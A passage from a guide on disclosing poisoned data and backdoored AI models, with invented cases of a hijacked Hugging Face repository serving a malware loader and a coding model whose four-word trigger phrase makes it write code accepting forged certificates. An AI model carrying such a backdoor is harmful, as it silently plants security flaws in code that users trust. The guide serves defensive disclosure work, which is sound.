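Someone reporting poisoned data or backdoored weights has to judge whether she has a particular reason to doubt the producer, such as an unexplained change to the files, a new maintainer whom nobody seems to know, or an explanation from the producer that the repository's history contradicts. The backdoor alone isn't such a reason, since a stranger could have planted it through a few hundred web pages. If she has no particular reason for doubt, she should start with the producer, who is probably honest and, if so, best able to help. If she does have one and the problem seems to lie in an upload, she should start with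 the host, which can examine its upload records in an afternoon. If the problem seems to lie in the training, she should start with a coordinator, because testing a backdoor takes people who know how to repeat an experiment on a language model.

The 24-hour limit is a compromise based on how quickly PyPI closes most reports. Waiting that long exposes few people if a model has 36 downloads a day, but it would allow more than a million downloads at the rate of the March attack on LiteLLM. Someone who finds a malicious release in a very popular package should warn the public within the hour, as soon as a second person has read the code.

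### A hijacked account with a malicious loader

Suppose an engineer at a hospital software company tests a medical imaging model from a well-known university laboratory. The model needs a Python script from the laboratory's Hugging Face repository, so her program has `trust_remote_code` turned on. At 09:00 her test machine blocks a connection to an unfamiliar server. The repository's history shows that someone changed the script at 02:10 that morning so that it downloads and runs a program from that server. The model's page shows about 900 downloads a day.

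She saves both versions of the script with their hashes, and a colleague reads the new one and agrees with her about what it does. This takes an hour, and they don't need to run the downloaded program or connect to the server again.

At 10:00 she emails Hugging Face's security team. She identifies the exact upload, quotes the lines that fetch and run the program, and asks the team to save the login records, block the repository and look for the same server address elsewhere. She adds that an intruder may control the laboratory's account, so the team should not send questions there. She also reports the server to the company that hosts it.

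She then phones the laboratory, using the number on the university's main website because an intruder could have changed the contact details on the model's page. Before explaining anything, she asks whether anyone there updated the model at 02:10. The head of the laboratory says no. The engineer tells him what she found and suggests that he cancel the account's access tokens, check for other uploads and call Hugging Face himself.

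Hugging Face blocks the repository at 15:00. By then, at the average rate, people have downloaded the altered version about 480 times. A few minutes later, the engineer publishes a notice with the upload's identifier, the hash, the server address and advice to treat any computer that ran the script as compromised. She reports that the laboratory denies making the change, and she doesn't speculate about who did. If she had written only to the account and allowed two weeks for a reply, people could have downloaded the altered version another 12,600 times.

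If the head of the laboratory had said on the telephone that the update was his and that the program collected crash reports, the engineer would have told Hugging Face at once. Hugging Face could have kept the file blocked while someone examined the program. Lying would have gained the laboratory nothing, because Hugging Face would still have decided whether to restore the file. If the explanation was true, the laboratory would have lost some hours of downloads and learned that users dislike scripts that fetch unexplained programs.

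If Hugging Face had not replied by 10:00 the next day, she would have published anyway and sent the notice to CERT/CC. By then the laboratory would probably have regained its account and could have removed the script itself. In the real LiteLLM and telnyx attacks, PyPI staff also contacted the maintainers.

### A suspected backdoor in a large developer's weights

Suppose an independent researcher is testing a coding model whose weights a large company has published. She finds that an odd four-word phrase makes the model write programs that accept forged security certificates. Without the phrase, it almost never does. She has repeated the test with new prompts and suitable controls. The company has also published the base model, which writes safe code with or without the phrase.

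Judging by the comparison with the base model, the behaviour probably entered during fine-tuning, which the company did itself. The company may have bought a poisoned dataset in good faith, an employee may have added the poisoned examples, or the company may have wanted the backdoor. She can't tell which from the weights, so she has reason to doubt the company's security mailbox, because whoever reads it might be involved.

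She chooses CERT/CC first because the company's bounty programme would deliver the report to the suspect and might forbid her to publish. FLARE-AI would add the company as a recipient as soon as she named the model, so if she uses it, she removes the company and sends the report only to CERT/CC.

On the first day, she saves the model's files and their hashes, then submits the report through VINCE with the phrase, the prompts and all the answers. She asks CERT/CC not to add the company to the case until somebody else has repeated the test. She also asks CERT/CC to count its usual 45 days from her report, because the count would otherwise start only when it contacts the company.

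Suppose AISIRT or an outside laboratory confirms the result on day 10, using its own copy of the model. CERT/CC then calls the company's head of security, describes the behaviour and asks for written confirmation that the company has preserved the fine-tuning data, the training code and the records of who changed them. CERT/CC withholds the trigger phrase until it receives that confirmation. The company can't alter the evidence in the published weights, because others have copies, but it could delete the records showing how the backdoor got there.

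The company does need the phrase soon afterwards. An honest company would search its training data for the phrase, and might find in an afternoon that it came from 300 examples supplied by a contractor. It could then check which other models had used the same data. Withholding the phrase for weeks would delay this work at honest companies, which are the most likely producers, to guard against the rarer complicit ones. A complicit company already knows the phrase, so sharing it reveals only what the finder knows.

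CERT/CC tells Hugging Face at about the same time and asks it to prepare a warning for the model's page. On day 45, or earlier if the company has a corrected model or someone uses the backdoor, CERT/CC publishes a note. The note names the affected version, explains that certain inputs make the model write insecure code, and advises users to review programs it has written. CERT/CC leaves out the trigger phrase, although people who know that one exists may eventually find it.

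If nobody can reproduce the result, the researcher shouldn't publish an accusation. She can ask how the two tests differed, since a different chat template or a compressed copy of the weights might explain the failure. If CERT/CC declines the case for lack of time, she can take the same evidence to a national coordinator in Europe or to a university group with enough computing power to run the model.

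### The risk of wronging an innocent producer

Reporters who tell the host before they tell the producer can harm someone who did nothing wrong. The host may block a model that a small company depends on for its income, and customers may remember the warning longer than the correction. Suspicious code often has an ordinary explanation. Hugging Face writes in *Third-party scanner*, its page on JFrog's tool, that code inside model weights "is not always malicious".

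The size of this harm depends on what the host does with the report. Deleting a project and announcing that it contained malware is hard to undo, whereas PyPI's quarantine is reversible. PyPI staff contacted some owners of quarantined projects, and at least one corrected a rule violation (PyPI, 2024). In the same post, PyPI expressed concern that automatic quarantine could cause "undue harm to legitimate projects". A model host could reduce the harm further by blocking only the suspicious upload and continuing to serve the previous version, if it has checked that version.

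An innocent producer also benefits from a quick block. If an intruder is using its account, every further download creates another victim who may blame the producer. The laboratory in the invented case lost access to its own repository for an afternoon, but without the block it would have kept distributing malware under its name.

The objection is stronger for weights and data. Nobody can confirm a backdoor by reading a file, an honest producer may be the only one able to trace it, and a false accusation could damage the producer's reputation for years. This is why, in the table, those reports go to the producer unless there is a particular reason to doubt it. If there is, the finder needs outside confirmation before issuing any warning about weights. She needs less for poisoned data from a hijacked or complicit producer, because other people can read the suspicious examples themselves. A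 producer that doesn't see the evidence before publication loses a chance to point out an error. The finder can reduce that loss by having someone with no stake in the result try to prove her wrong, and by prominently correcting her notice if the producer later shows that she made a mistake.

### The recipients' own interests

Hosts and coordinators have their own interests in how reports are handled. Hugging Face earns money from companies that publish models on its site, and a warning about a popular model embarrasses both Hugging Face and the publisher. Hugging Face also helped design the new channels. One of FLARE-AI's lead authors works there, and its staff contributed to the SAFE draft. PyPI's policy page lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among its sponsors, and all four publish Python packages. CERT/CC needs developers to keep responding to it, so it may be slower to treat one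 of them as a suspect than a finder would like.

The cases described earlier contain no evidence that any of these organisations suppressed a report to protect a sponsor or partner. Lack of staff is a better-documented problem. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* reports that AI tools have greatly increased the number of vulnerability reports. The team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, used to receive about nine reports and enquiries a month and was receiving about 70 by August 2026. People outside an organisation cannot tell whether a report is unopened or being suppressed.

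The finder should report to two recipients with different interests, such as the host and a coordinator, and give each a date on which she will publish. The host is less likely to ignore the report if it knows that a coordinator has the same evidence. Each extra recipient makes a leak more likely, so two is usually enough until the file is blocked. The finder should not sign a confidentiality agreement or accept a bounty that takes away her right to publish.

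Sometimes the host and the producer are the same company. Alibaba, for example, runs ModelScope and publishes its Qwen models there. If a finder suspects a backdoor in an official Qwen release, a report to ModelScope would go to the producer. She should start with a coordinator instead, and could ask Hugging Face, which distributes many of the same models, to compare its copies with ModelScope's.
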